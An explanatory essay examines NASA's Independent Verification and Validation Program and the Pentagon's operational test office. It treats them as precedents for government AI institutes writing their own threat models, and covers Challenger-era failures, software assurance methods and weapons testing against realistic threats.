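# NASA's software checkers and the Pentagon's weapons test office as precedents for government AI threat modeling

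## Two offices that check systems for the US government

NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program and the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation check complex systems that other organisations build. The NASA program is based in Fairmont, West Virginia, and analyses the software of selected space missions. The Pentagon office oversees realistic testing of new weapons and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. Both exist because whoever builds a system has reasons to believe that it works, and usually also decides which failures to look for.

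Several governments now run public institutes that evaluate advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some people want these institutes to write their own account of how an AI system could cause harm, instead of reviewing the developer's, and they cite the NASA program and the Pentagon test office as precedents. But both offices rely on the organizations they check more than the usual description suggests. The NASA program depends on documents and code that the developer supplies, and the armed services run most of the tests that the Pentagon office oversees.

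### Why a builder's own checks fall short

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its seven crew, because a rubber seal (an O-ring) in one of its solid-fuel boosters had failed. The physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA's internal risk estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. Managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The fleet eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights. Feynman thought the managers may have wanted to promise the government success to protect NASA's funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure. Sincere belief is harder to fix, because telling people to be honest doesn't change it.

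NASA engineers had to justify in writing keeping the design of each critical part as it was, and the engineers responsible for the design usually wrote the justification. A National Research Council committee reviewed many of these documents in *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). In the December 1982 document for the booster, the engineers listed eighteen motors that had not failed and 1,076 joints on the Titan III rocket that had passed their tests. They left out the differences between the Titan's joint and the Shuttle's, a failure during a burst test, and the O-ring erosion that NASA had already seen on the second Shuttle flight. The committee objected only to the omissions, so a reader who checked the document line by line could have found nothing wrong with it.

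The builder also chooses what to examine. NASA's main method was the failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part could fail and what would happen next. The committee found that these analyses did not treat software or human error as possible causes of failure. NASA's ground rules also excluded the Shuttle's primary structure, assuming it had an ample margin of safety. NASA's answer on software was to class all of it as critical and fix each fault as soon as testing revealed it, but this dealt only with the faults that were found.

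NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a topic in the agency's software handbook, argues that a developer can cope with size and complexity by adding people, but that more people won't make it objective about its own work, because even its testers feel that the software is "theirs". It adds that problems came to light well into operations on the Shuttle and the International Space Station, even though NASA's best engineers had worked on both.

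### How the NASA program began

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recommended in 1986 that NASA create a safety office that was independent of its programs and reported directly to the head of the agency. The commission also asked for an audit panel from the National Research Council, and that panel's 1988 evaluation addressed software.

IBM wrote the Shuttle's flight software under contract. A second IBM group, which did not report to the development manager, checked it, and NASA then tested it in a laboratory at Johnson Space Center. NASA regarded this as adequate independent checking. The committee doubted that a second group at the same contractor was "sufficiently independent", and recommended that NASA give responsibility for approving the software checks to bodies outside both the Shuttle program and the NASA centres that developed and operated the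 Shuttle. A later committee's report, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (National Academies Press), classed IBM's arrangement as "internal" checking and warned that a team from the developers' own company and culture is prone to errors of omission.

Bad software had not prompted any of this. The 1988 committee thought well of the process and noted that the software had never created a problem in Shuttle operations. Two years earlier, Feynman had gone further, rating the software checking "of the highest quality" and admiring the checking group's "adversary attitude" towards the developers. But Feynman was describing how the checkers behaved, while the committee was worried about the structure around them. NASA staff and contractors worked so closely that their roles had blurred, which helps teamwork but weakens checks and balances.

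The good record made an outside check hard to defend inside NASA. In 1988 the agency expanded a contract with Intermetrics, which had no part in developing the Shuttle's software, and paid it about $4 million a year to check that software. By early 1991 the Shuttle program planned to end the checks. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the plan. GAO (1991) reported that the program had adopted 6 of 219 recommendations from Intermetrics and had dismissed the rest, postponed them to later versions, or not yet reviewed them. Program officials took this as evidence that the work added little value. GAO's auditors still wanted an outside checker because an undetected error could kill a crew. The program could have adopted so few recommendations because they were poor or because it did not want to act on them, so the figure does not show which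 side was right.

NASA then asked the National Research Council for another opinion. A new committee concluded in 1992 that the Shuttle's software process was inadequate without the outside check. By then, the check cost $3.2 million of the roughly $100 million NASA spent each year on developing and assuring the software. NASA kept the check as a permanent part of the program.

Congress had meanwhile ordered NASA, in its fiscal year 1992 appropriation, to give West Virginia University $10 million for a verification and validation facility, which the university's research corporation finished in Fairmont in May 1994. *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, explains that the program exists because developers have an "inherent conflict" in proving that their own software works. At the time of the audit, 224 of the program's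 273 workers were contractors, so its independence depends on whose work the contractors check and who directs them.

### How the Pentagon test office began

The concern at NASA was that a contractor checked its own code, and at the Pentagon that the department tested weapons it was already committed to buying.

Steven Hutchison, a Pentagon testing official, recounts that David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, made "fly before you buy" one of his purchasing rules in 1971 and created a Director for Test and Evaluation in charge of all testing. The Pentagon thus already had a test director when GAO officials testified to Congress in June 1983 on a bill about operational testing. According to GAO's summary of the testimony, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), the Pentagon was short of aerial targets and devices that simulate enemy electronic warfare. As a result,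 it was fielding major weapons "with little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities".

*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives the better-known account of the office's origin. It traces the office to the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in combat in Vietnam, and to the embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Members of Congress gave the same account in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), but they cite POGO for it, so the letter is not separate confirmation. Better testing might have caught the M16's faults before the Army issued the rifle. Tests did reveal the Sergeant York's faults, so the need there was for someone with no stake in the gun to report them.

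The Senate backed the new office by 91 votes to 5, despite what the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* describes as vehement objections from the Pentagon. CounselStack's copy of the law dates it to 24 September 1983. According to OpenJurist's *10 USC 139*, the President appoints the director from civilian life, without regard to political affiliation and with the Senate's consent. The President can remove the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director's reports go directly to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, according to the website of the office, known as DOT&E. Packard could create his test director by his own decision, and a later official could have undone it the same way. The 1983 office is established by statute, but the Secretary of Defense still cut its staff by about three-quarters in 2025.

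Congress widened the law in 1986 to cover live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to learn whether it and its crew would survive. According to POGO, Congress did this because survivability tests of the Army's M2 Bradley fighting vehicle had been unrealistic.

### Verification, validation, operational tests and threat models

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its users need under real conditions, which includes asking whether the requirements were right. An inspector who measures a new school's fire doors and compares them with the architect's plans is doing verification. If the plans call for doors too heavy for a six-year-old to push open, a school built to those plans passes verification but fails validation.

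Many engineers don't distinguish verification from validation. GAO's auditors wrote in 1991 that the difference mattered only to theorists, and the industry glossary they quoted defined validation as a check for compliance with the software requirements. Under that definition, software built to a wrong requirement can pass both checks. The current standard that NASA reproduces in its handbook also requires validation to show that a piece of work "solves the right problem".

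A software fault nearly caused a NASA mission to fail in May 1992. The crew of the Shuttle Endeavour were trying to reach and repair an Intelsat communications satellite when the routine that calculated their engine firings failed to reach an answer. It held the Shuttle's position and velocity to a higher precision than the limits that bounded the calculation. Controllers worked around the fault by sending up a suitable value from the ground. The 1993 National Research Council committee attributed the problem to erroneous requirements. The contractors' inspections compared the code with its requirements and generally did not check whether the requirements were correct.

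In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions, whereas in an engineering test the developer's specialists try it under conditions they control. At the school, timing how fast a fire door opens is an engineering test, and an unannounced fire drill on a rainy day, with a substitute teacher in charge of one class, is an operational test. Under the 1983 law, an operational test takes place in the field, and its purpose is to determine whether the weapon is effective and suitable.

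A threat model is a reasoned account of who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and what they would need at each step. Suppose a head teacher worries that the school's laptops will be stolen. In one threat model, a stranger climbs through a ground-floor window at night and carries the laptops to a van. He needs a weak window catch and ten minutes before anyone answers the alarm. In another, a cleaner lets himself in during the holidays. He needs a key and the alarm code, so better window catches would not stop him.

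### Four levels of checking

Suppose a security company has fitted the school's alarm and written a report on how well it protects the laptops, but considered only the stranger at the window. The school's governors can check the company's work at four levels.

1. Read the developer's account. The governors go through the company's report and ask whether the reasoning holds together.
2. Redo the developer's analysis from its data. They take the company's sensor logs and work out for themselves how often the alarm missed an intruder.
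3. Run one's own tests against the developer's threat model. They pay someone to climb in through the window at night.
4. Write one's own threat model and test against that. They work out how they would steal the laptops themselves, think of the cleaner, and find out what a person with a key can do.

At level four, parallel threat modeling, the checker writes its own threat model without starting from the developer's and then compares the two. Reading can expose bad reasoning, reanalysis can expose bad arithmetic, and a fresh test can show that the developer's data were misleading, but all three will usually miss a danger that the developer never listed. The booster justification of December 1982 would have passed a careful reading, and probably also a reanalysis if the checkers had used only the evidence that the engineers chose to list.

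After the Challenger accident, NASA tried something close to level four. It ordered a second failure analysis for each main element of the Shuttle, from a contractor with no other work on that element. The National Research Council's committee recorded that the NASA centres did this differently. At Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, the outside contractor first wrote its own analysis, then compared it with the main contractor's and filed a formal notice on each disagreement. At Johnson, the outside contractors also wrote new analyses but filed no such notices. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, a single group that had not designed the equipment reworked the existing analysis, an approach nearer to level two.

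The committee worried at first about these differences, but it audited Johnson's process for the orbiter and accepted it as a reasonable alternative to Marshall's. It therefore did not consider the formal comparison essential. Even under Marshall's process, two teams that never saw each other's drafts could both leave out software as a cause of failure, because Marshall chose the method for both the main and outside contractors and NASA's failure analyses had no place for software.

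## How NASA's program works out for itself what could go wrong

The permanent program in Fairmont is too small to redo a mission's whole failure analysis the way contractors did for the Shuttle after the Challenger accident. NASA says a developer's software team is orders of magnitude larger than the team checking its work, so the program's analysts have to decide early where to look.

Suppose NASA is building an uncrewed Mars lander for $1.2 billion. Engines slow the lander's descent, and the software shuts them off when sensors in the legs detect the ground. The legs unfold about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt can trip a sensor for a fraction of a second. If the software stores that false signal and acts on it later, it will shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999, but the mission in this example, including its documents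 and scores, is fictional.

### Choosing the missions

NASA decides which missions must have the independent analysis mainly by what the agency stands to lose. According to *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page of the agency's software handbook, every crewed mission must have it, as must any mission that costs more than $1 billion over its lifetime or carries significant radioactive material. Missions costing between $250 million and $1 billion, and cheaper ones that NASA ranks as high priority, need it if their payload falls into one of NASA's two strictest risk classes.

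The head of a mission directorate, a NASA division that runs a family of missions, can add other missions. An earlier version of the rule left this decision to NASA's chief of safety, so it has moved closer to the people who run missions. If a mission qualifies but the program has no money for it, the mission must pay for the analysis itself or obtain a waiver.

The Mars lander qualifies on cost alone, but the likelihood of failure also plays a small part in these rules, since NASA can rank a cheap mission as high priority if it relies on unproven technology. Likelihood matters more when the program assesses risks across all its missions, because that assessment scores both the impact and the likelihood of a failure.

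### Ranking what the software does

The analysts begin by learning how the mission is supposed to work. They describe the system's goals, parts and operating environment in a document called the technical reference, which they keep up to date throughout the project. They also look through earlier missions for material that might apply.

They then divide the mission into capabilities, which are things it must be able to do, such as keeping its instruments warm or landing. One capability may depend on pieces of many software components. Gerek Whitman and Ryan Starn, two contractors at the program, explain the scoring in *Adaptive Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Reduces Risk of Software Impacting Safety*. Their subject is Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, where about 100 people check the software of six development efforts. They score each capability from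 one to five on three scales:

- the worst that could happen if the capability failed
- how much the capability depends on software
- how likely it is that the software contains defects

The analysts give the Mars lander's touchdown detection five for consequence, because a mistake would destroy the mission, and five for dependence on software, because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars and nobody on Earth could step in. They give it four for likelihood because the developer rewrote the sensor code late. The software for a soil camera gets two, three and two on the same measures, so they do not examine it.

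The program makes this ranking itself, but it must negotiate the resulting plan of work with the project, and a NASA safety official reviews the plan. NASA accepts in its standard that nobody can check all of a mission's software, and it makes the program and the project jointly responsible for balancing the risks against the money available.

The analysts rescore as they learn more. Once the risk in one area falls to an acceptable level, they move to another, even if they could still find something in the first. Whitman and Starn call this "Follow-the-Risk."

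This ranking is closest to level four, because the analysts decide for themselves which failures would matter most. But the scores do not describe how a failure would happen. An analyst who sees a score of five for touchdown knows to look there, and she still has to work out that the legs could cause a failure.

### From the ranking to the analysis

NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) lists what analysts should establish at each stage of a mission, from concept through requirements, design, code and testing to operation. At the design stage, for instance, they confirm that the design covers every requirement within their scope and adds no capability that the requirements don't call for. Each team chooses its own methods for meeting these goals.

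At every stage the analysts ask whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, avoid doing what it is not supposed to do, and respond as expected under adverse conditions. In *Technical Reference Suite Addressing Challenges of Providing Assurance for Fault Management* (2016), Fitz and Whitman define an adverse condition as one that will compromise the mission unless something responds effectively to the underlying fault.

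Much of this work consists of reading, as the team's review of the Curiosity rover shows. The rover, which landed on Mars in 2012, sleeps at night and runs a wake-up sequence each morning. According to *Fault Management Architectures and the Challenges of Providing Software Assurance* (Savarino, Fitz and colleagues, 2015), the program's team marked that sequence as critical and set out to show that the rover "will always wake up in a safe configuration". The team reviewed the requirements, design, code and test documents and found only minor issues. After considering all three questions, it told the project that the rover would wake up safely.

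The team chose its own objective, but its evidence came from the developer's documents, so its checking was mostly at level one. Analysts reach level two when they run their own tools on the developer's source code, as NASA requires.

For the Mars lander, the team sets the objective that the engines shut down only when the lander is on the ground. The developer's requirement reads, "When any leg sensor reports contact, the software shall shut down the engines." The code does this, so it passes verification. It also satisfies the first of the three questions, because the engines stop at touchdown. An analyst uncovers the fault by applying the second question and asking whether the engines could stop too early. She looks for every event that could trip a sensor and finds a mechanical test report in which unfolding the legs tripped one.

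She might not have found it if she had relied on the project's own list of hazards. Fitz and Whitman argue that the people checking a mission need to know about adverse conditions "beyond those defined by the project itself". In 2016 the program was building a database of such conditions, drawn from earlier missions, hazard analyses and known security weaknesses. Analysts could search it by type of mission, component or cause. An analyst could look up landing sensors, for example, and learn of false signals on another spacecraft before opening the developer's hazard report. That is level-four work, because the idea comes from outside the developer's account. The database was still a prototype with a basic interface, and even a finished one would hold only conditions that somebody had already recorded.

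The program's work on security comes closer to a threat model in the sense used here. Under the framework, analysts trace an attack from its entry point, through the mission's systems, to a consequence that would matter. They judge its likelihood by how hard access would be, what the attacker can do, and how exposed the necessary information is. But for many of the framework's security goals, analysts check whether the project's own list of threats is current, documented and correct for the mission.

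### Writing up a problem and closing it

When analysts find a defect, they write a technical issue memorandum, which describes the problem and grades its severity. Colleagues give memoranda in the two most serious grades an extra review before the program sends them to the project. The program then tracks each memorandum until the issue is closed. If the analysts suspect a problem but can't point to a defect, they record a risk instead.

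For the Mars lander, the analyst writes that the requirement does not state when the software should start using the leg sensors, that the code stores early signals, and that the engines could therefore stop 40 metres above the ground. She gives the issue the most serious grade. Her colleagues look for a reason it could not happen and find none. The developer agrees to clear any stored signal just before the software starts checking for touchdown. The program checks the new requirement and code, looks for a test that covers the legs unfolding, and closes the issue.

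The developer might instead reply that the jolt is too brief to matter. The program has to make sure that the project addresses each issue, but its analysts can only recommend changes, and the project's managers decide whether to make them. The analysts can still record the disagreement as a risk. NASA's *Guidelines for Risk Management* (2017) allow "risk elevation", which moves the decision about a risk to a higher level of the organisation.

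The analysts attend the project's technical meetings and try to keep pace with its work, because a defect costs more to fix once the developer has settled its documents and built on them. This brings them close to the people they are checking, much as NASA staff and contractors on the Shuttle worked so closely that their roles became less distinct.

### Keeping track of confidence

The Artemis teams had trouble comparing their results because the Orion capsule team and the rocket team did not necessarily mean the same thing by "high risk." This made it hard to give NASA one consistent account before the first Artemis flight. In response, the program built a tool called A-SCAN, which tracks how much confidence the analysts' work justifies.

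It starts from an assurance case, a structured argument in which smaller claims support a larger one until evidence can support each of the smallest claims directly. "The lander touches down safely" might rest on one claim that the engines slow it enough and another that they don't stop early. The tool then works with four quantities for each claim:

1. Inherent confidence is what the analysts grant before doing any work. It is lower if the software is complex or the developer's practices are poor.
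2. Target confidence is how sure they need to be. It rises with the damage a failure would do and with the part that software plays.
3. Earned confidence comes from their analysis. Each goal in the technical framework carries a weight, and a team earns more of that weight by using more rigorous methods on better evidence.
4. Doubt comes from open issues, which lower confidence according to their number and severity.

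Suppose the claim about the Mars lander's engines has an inherent confidence of 60 and a target of 90. Reading the requirements and code adds 10 points and running tests adds 15, for a total of 85, but the open memorandum about the leg sensors takes off 20. When the developer fixes the fault and the issue closes, the total returns to 85. The team can then do more work or report the missing five points as remaining risk. This arithmetic is simplified. The real tool uses the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which separates uncertainty about a claim from disbelief in it, so missing evidence does not count as evidence against the claim.

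Whitman and Starn warn that confidence does not mean reliability, so a claim at 90 does not have a 90 per cent chance of being true. The score measures how much of the possible checking the program has done, and completing every goal in its framework counts as the maximum. The unfolding legs cannot lower the score if nobody on the team has written a claim that depends on them. The teams add a margin for dangers they haven't thought of, but they cannot measure how large it should be.

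Another weakness is that A-SCAN calls for no analysis when inherent confidence already reaches the target. The Shuttle's managers reasoned similarly when they tried to end the outside check on software with a good record. A-SCAN offsets this weakness by setting a high target wherever a failure could kill a crew, but the analysts still have to judge the developer correctly at the start.

### Running the flight software

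Running a program shows whether it does what its code suggests it should. For Artemis, the NASA program built a simulator called ARRISTOTLE, which imitates the rocket, its upper stage, the Orion capsule and the ground equipment entirely in software. The simulator runs the actual flight and ground software. Testers can inject a fault, pause the simulation to examine it, and study detailed logs afterwards.

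Whitman and Starn explain that a mission's ordinary testing covers only a limited set of abnormal situations. A dedicated team therefore picks cases that other kinds of analysis handle badly, especially those in which several Artemis systems affect one another. It has to pick carefully because testing takes a lot of money and staff time.

For the Mars lander, a tester would run the developer's flight software through a simulated descent, trip one leg sensor as the legs unfold, and see whether the engines stop early. This is level three if she takes the scenario from the developer's hazard report, and level four if she thought of it herself. If the simulation doesn't include the legs jolting their sensors and she doesn't inject the false signal herself, the test will miss the fault.

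### The program's own models of a mission

Around 2007 the program tried something more ambitious, the system reference model. *A Framework for Computer-aided Validation* (Drusinsky, Michael and Shing, 2007), a report the program paid for, describes the model as a way for the checking team to record its own understanding of the problem and of how any system that solves it should behave. The program had previously scored software components for risk and then examined them by hand. Sordi and Sybor, two US Navy lieutenants, objected in *An Approach for Developing and Validating Libraries of Temporal Formal Specifications* (2008) that such scoring cannot show whether the developer is building the right system.

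A team built a reference model from documents that describe what the mission is for, such as mission statements and plans for operating it, and deliberately did not start from the developer's requirements. The work went through several steps:

1. The team agreed how much of the mission to model and in how much detail.
2. It wrote out the mission's main goals as use cases, which are short accounts of someone or something using the system to achieve a result.
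3. It broke these down into detailed sequences of events, including "misuse cases" for things the system should never do.
4. It turned the most important behaviours into formal assertions, which are statements precise enough for a computer to check.
5. It tested the assertions on made-up scenarios, first one at a time, then within the limits of the system they described, and finally all together to find contradictions.

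The team could then compare the model with the developer's work. If the developer had produced suitable design models, the team could copy them into a tool and embed the assertions in them. The tool would run hundreds of thousands of automatically generated sequences of events and report any that broke an assertion. If the team had only the finished code, it could run the code and use the assertions to monitor it.

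For the Mars lander, the team reads in the mission plan that the engines should slow the craft until it reaches the ground, so it writes the assertion that the engines stay on until the lander has touched down. The developer's requirement to shut them down "when any leg sensor reports contact" looks wrong next to that assertion, because a sensor can report contact when there is none. The team can raise this before the developer writes any code, and without knowing anything about the legs.

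This is the closest NASA has come to parallel threat modeling. But the team mainly described how the mission should work, and covered what could go wrong through the misuse cases and adverse conditions. The team also built its model from the mission's own planning documents, so an error in them could end up in both the model and the requirements.

There seems to be little public evidence of what the models caught. The framework report and the thesis mostly explain how to build and check them, using examples such as a car's interior lights. *Use cases in an IV&V system reference model* (Dabney and Facemire, 2010) described early results, but referred to the approach as one the program had "explored".

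By 2023 the program's framework required analysts to document their own understanding of a system but did not require a formal model of it, and the program still used a risk ranking to decide what to analyse. Cost is the most likely reason for the change. Sordi and Sybor called writing new assertions each time slow and error-prone, and they found that almost all of their own were ambiguous at first. For example, "Whenever P then Q within T" is ambiguous if P happens twice, because T could be measured from either occurrence. They proposed a library of tested assertions that teams could reuse, and Otani, Michael and Shing, in *Software reuse in the IV&V of system of systems*, also turned to reuse to make the checking more productive. The program's budget has to cover many missions, and time spent perfecting a model leaves less for checking the developer's code.

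### What the program needs from the developer

Almost all of this work depends on material from the project, and NASA makes supplying it one of the project's key responsibilities. The analysts learn about a mission from concept studies, operating plans and requirements that the development team provides. A technical issue memorandum records a defect in something the developer has produced, so there can't be one before then. The simulator needs flight software to run.

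Whitman and Starn note that a team may have to postpone its most important analysis because the developer's documents aren't ready. Fitz and Whitman wrote in 2016 that the program still planned its work around receiving traditional requirements, designs and test records, while some of NASA's most complex missions were adopting ways of working that don't produce them in the usual form. The program had to change its methods to suit the developers.

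A reference model needs the least from the developer, because a team can write one from the mission's goals alone. Without any of the developer's documents, the Mars lander's checkers could still assert that the engines must stay on until touchdown, and an analyst who knew of the Mars Polar Lander could ask whether the legs might trigger a false touchdown signal. She would need the code, or a test that ran it, to find out whether this lander's software stores that signal.

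## How the Pentagon test office tests against a realistic enemy

The Pentagon test office depends on the organisations it checks in a different way, because the armed services run the tests it reports on. The office approves the plan for a test, sends observers, analyses the results and reports on them. Congress must receive the report before full production starts, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. CBS News overstated the office's role in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, when it reported that the office had taken on the testing of all Pentagon weapons and that none could go into full production without its "signoff".

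### Who runs the tests

The company building a new weapon first runs engineering tests with the program office, the team inside the Army, Navy or another service that manages the purchase. Under section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the director of the Pentagon test office may advise on these tests but may not be responsible for them.

The services' own test agencies run operational tests. For example, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center does most of the Air Force's testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). The weapon manufacturer's employees may take part only in work they would do in combat, such as repairs.

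The office does not follow every weapon. It keeps an oversight list, which held 173 programs in 2025, according to the GAO figures that the Office of Senator Warren published. The largest purchases go on the list by law, and the director can add others. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs this work, sets out the usual steps for a weapon on the list:

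1. A working group set up by the program office drafts a master plan for all the weapon's testing, and the Pentagon test office reviews and approves it.
2. The service's test agency writes a detailed plan for each operational test. The test can't begin until the office has approved that plan and the resources for it.
3. The test agency runs the test. If it wants to depart from the plan, the office has to agree. The test leader may go ahead if the office's representatives can't be reached in time, but must tell the office as soon as possible.
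4. If the agency loses required data or fails to collect it, the test is incomplete unless the office waives the requirement.
5. The agency and the office analyse the data separately, and each writes a report.

Approving the plan matters because later analysis can't make up for an attack that the testers never staged. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the master plan needs many drafts to make sure nothing important is missing. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, agreed that the plan was among the office's main contributions. He also called the office "burdensome" and thought scaling back its work might make some sense.

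### What the law lets the director do

The director can see any Pentagon records or data he considers necessary for his work, and can require that his observers attend the preparation for an operational test and the test itself. He can take his views to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. A December 2025 amendment made him responsible for ensuring that operational testing supports the objectives of the Pentagon's purchasing system. This responsibility could conflict with his other duties if a program is in a hurry.

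Section 4171, *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, sets out the test office's powers over individual weapons. A major weapon normally starts with low-rate production, a small first run. The Pentagon can't move to full-rate production until the service has completed the initial operational test and Congress has received the director's report. The director decides how many units the program must buy for testing, and the program pays for the tests. An assessment based only on computer models, simulations or program documents does not count as an operational test, so much of what the NASA program does for a spacecraft would not satisfy this law.

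In the report, the director separately assesses whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments. The timing is less strict if the Pentagon decides to field a weapon before the full-rate decision. The director must then report as soon as practicable after the decision to field it, by which time troops may already have the weapon.

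Section 4172 of govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires live-fire testers to fire munitions that an enemy would probably use, at a vehicle carrying its normal load of fuel and explosives. The Secretary can waive the test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but has to certify that to Congress and explain how the Pentagon will assess the vehicle instead.

The director must also send Congress an annual report, with an unclassified version if the original is classified. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to Senator Warren's office.

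In December 2025, Congress created an alternative route for programs that the Secretary designates and for new programs involving software and related hardware. These programs don't need an approved master plan or an initial operational test. The services may use data from the companies, with a process for checking those data independently "if needed". In return, the office gets unrestricted access to all the raw test data and must assess whether the program is collecting enough. It can still point out that a test was too easy, but it can't require its approval before testing starts.

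### Analysing the same data twice

Suppose a ship faces ten target drones in a test and shoots down eight. The test agency decides not to count the two misses because those drones flew off course, and it reports eight successes out of eight. Anyone who receives only that summary has to trust the agency's decision, but an analyst with the flight tracks can see how far off course the drones were and whether a real missile might fly the same way.

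The office has therefore insisted on receiving the underlying data. In DOT&E's *Timely Provision of Test Data* (2010), the director told the services that independent assessment covers data "both raw and processed".

The office has never done all of this with its own staff. It has relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs a federally funded research centre. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), IDA's analysts supported the office under contract, and IDA managed the repository that held the test data. When the Secretary of Defense ended the office's contractor support in 2025, the office's staff went about two months without the repository, though the director still had the same legal right to the data. GAO has since asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

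By law, the director can't hire a contractor to advise on testing a weapon that the contractor helped to develop, build or test, unless the director explains in writing why the advice will still be impartial. The Pentagon's inspector general reviews each of these exceptions.

### Who describes the enemy

A ship's defences can look excellent against a slow missile flying in a straight line, so the choice of enemy largely determines the test result. That choice starts from a threat assessment that intelligence staff write for the particular weapon, so neither the company nor the testers make it alone.

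The Pentagon calls this document the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report, or VOLT. It replaced the System Threat Assessment Report, which, according to AcqNotes' *System Threat Assessment Report (STAR)*, assessed a potential enemy's ability to "neutralize or degrade" a weapon under development. According to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT)*, the service buying the weapon produces the current report. The Defense Intelligence Agency validates reports for the largest programs, and the service validates the rest. Each program on the test office's oversight list needs a report specific to that weapon, unless both the office and the official who approves the purchase agree to waive it.

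The test office still used the name VOLT in its account of fiscal year 2025, but the surrounding process is changing. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records that the Pentagon replaced its system for setting weapon requirements in January 2026.

The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) requires planners to consider the threat a weapon will face at least ten years after troops can first use it. Planners also track critical intelligence parameters, which are enemy capabilities that would seriously weaken the weapon if they crossed a certain threshold. For example, if a ship's guns can't hit anything faster than a given speed, that speed could be a parameter. When an enemy crosses the threshold, the program manager must call a meeting of senior officials to decide how to respond.

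The test office has some influence on the assessment through a unit it set up with the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2000. *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, a chapter of the office's annual report, describes the unit's review of the assessment for the US missile defence system. The unit's analysts identified emerging threats and passed the office's concerns to the assessment's author at an intelligence centre. The office can therefore argue that an assessment is out of date, but it does not write the assessments itself.

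### Standing in for the enemy

Testers rarely have the enemy's actual weapon, so they use stand-ins such as a drone that flies like a missile, a transmitter that imitates a radar, or a computer model of a jammer. Under the 2020 instruction, a stand-in must be validated and then accredited before an operational test. Specialists validate it by comparing it with what intelligence agencies know about the real weapon. An official accredits it by accepting it as good enough for a particular use.

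The office's joint unit oversees much of the validation of stand-ins and estimates how far each one differs from the real thing. In fiscal year 2025 it supported 14 validation efforts, including work for the F-35 fighter and the B-21 bomber. It also maintains a database of more than 2,000 stand-ins, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment.

The office sometimes supplies part of the simulated enemy itself. When the Army was preparing to test a self-driving transport vehicle that senses its surroundings with lasers, the office's Center for Countermeasures found that it could imitate an enemy using lasers to interfere with those sensors, though the Army remained in charge of the test.

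If no stand-in is good enough, the test agency has to list the gap in its test plan as a limitation and estimate how it will affect the results. The office can refuse to approve the plan, or it can let the test proceed and report what the test could not show. Because a better stand-in can take years to develop, the choice is often between an imperfect test and a long delay.

The office also reports testing gaps that affect many programs at once. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, another DOT&E chapter on fiscal year 2025, it called for a moving target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, and for enough aircraft with modern radars and jammers to play enemy fighters. It also warned that rival countries were developing weapons faster than the Pentagon could build validated models of those weapons.

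### Teams that attack the network

The Pentagon tests weapons against cyber attack much as it does against missiles or jamming. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) provides for two kinds of test. In a cooperative test, specialists work with the program's staff to find as many weaknesses as possible. In an adversarial test, a team plays the enemy while the weapon's usual operators and network defenders try to carry out their mission.

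The adversarial test covers people as well as software. Testers check whether the crew notices the attack, whether the defenders can limit the damage, and how quickly everyone can get back to the mission. A small weakness in the code may do more harm than a serious one if the defenders take longer to notice and stop the attack that exploits it.

The standard for realism again comes from intelligence. Before tests of the command network for the Patriot air defence system, the joint unit's analysts gave the testers information about active attackers so that the testers could copy their methods. This stops a team from inventing an implausibly powerful attacker, but it also limits the team to methods that intelligence agencies have already seen. A successful attack proves that a way in exists, but if the attack fails, there may still be one that the team did not find in the time it had.

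The office published several reports on such work in fiscal year 2024, including one on an Army command-post system and one on the cyber survivability of the Air Operations Center, according to a DOT&E list. A year later, it asked for more trained teams to act as attackers.

### Missiles aimed at a ship

The office's published findings on the Navy's defences against anti-ship cruise missiles show how a threat assessment, a test and a finding connect. The assessments are secret, but the office describes the missiles in general terms. Some fly faster than sound and swerve to avoid defensive fire, some dive steeply at the end of their flight, and hybrids approach below the speed of sound and then accelerate past it.

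The Navy tests ships against anti-ship missiles by launching target drones. The GQM-163 represents supersonic missiles and the BQM-177 subsonic ones. For the final, close-range stage of an attack, the Navy has traditionally used an unmanned ship fitted with the defences under test, so that a failed interception would not endanger a crew.

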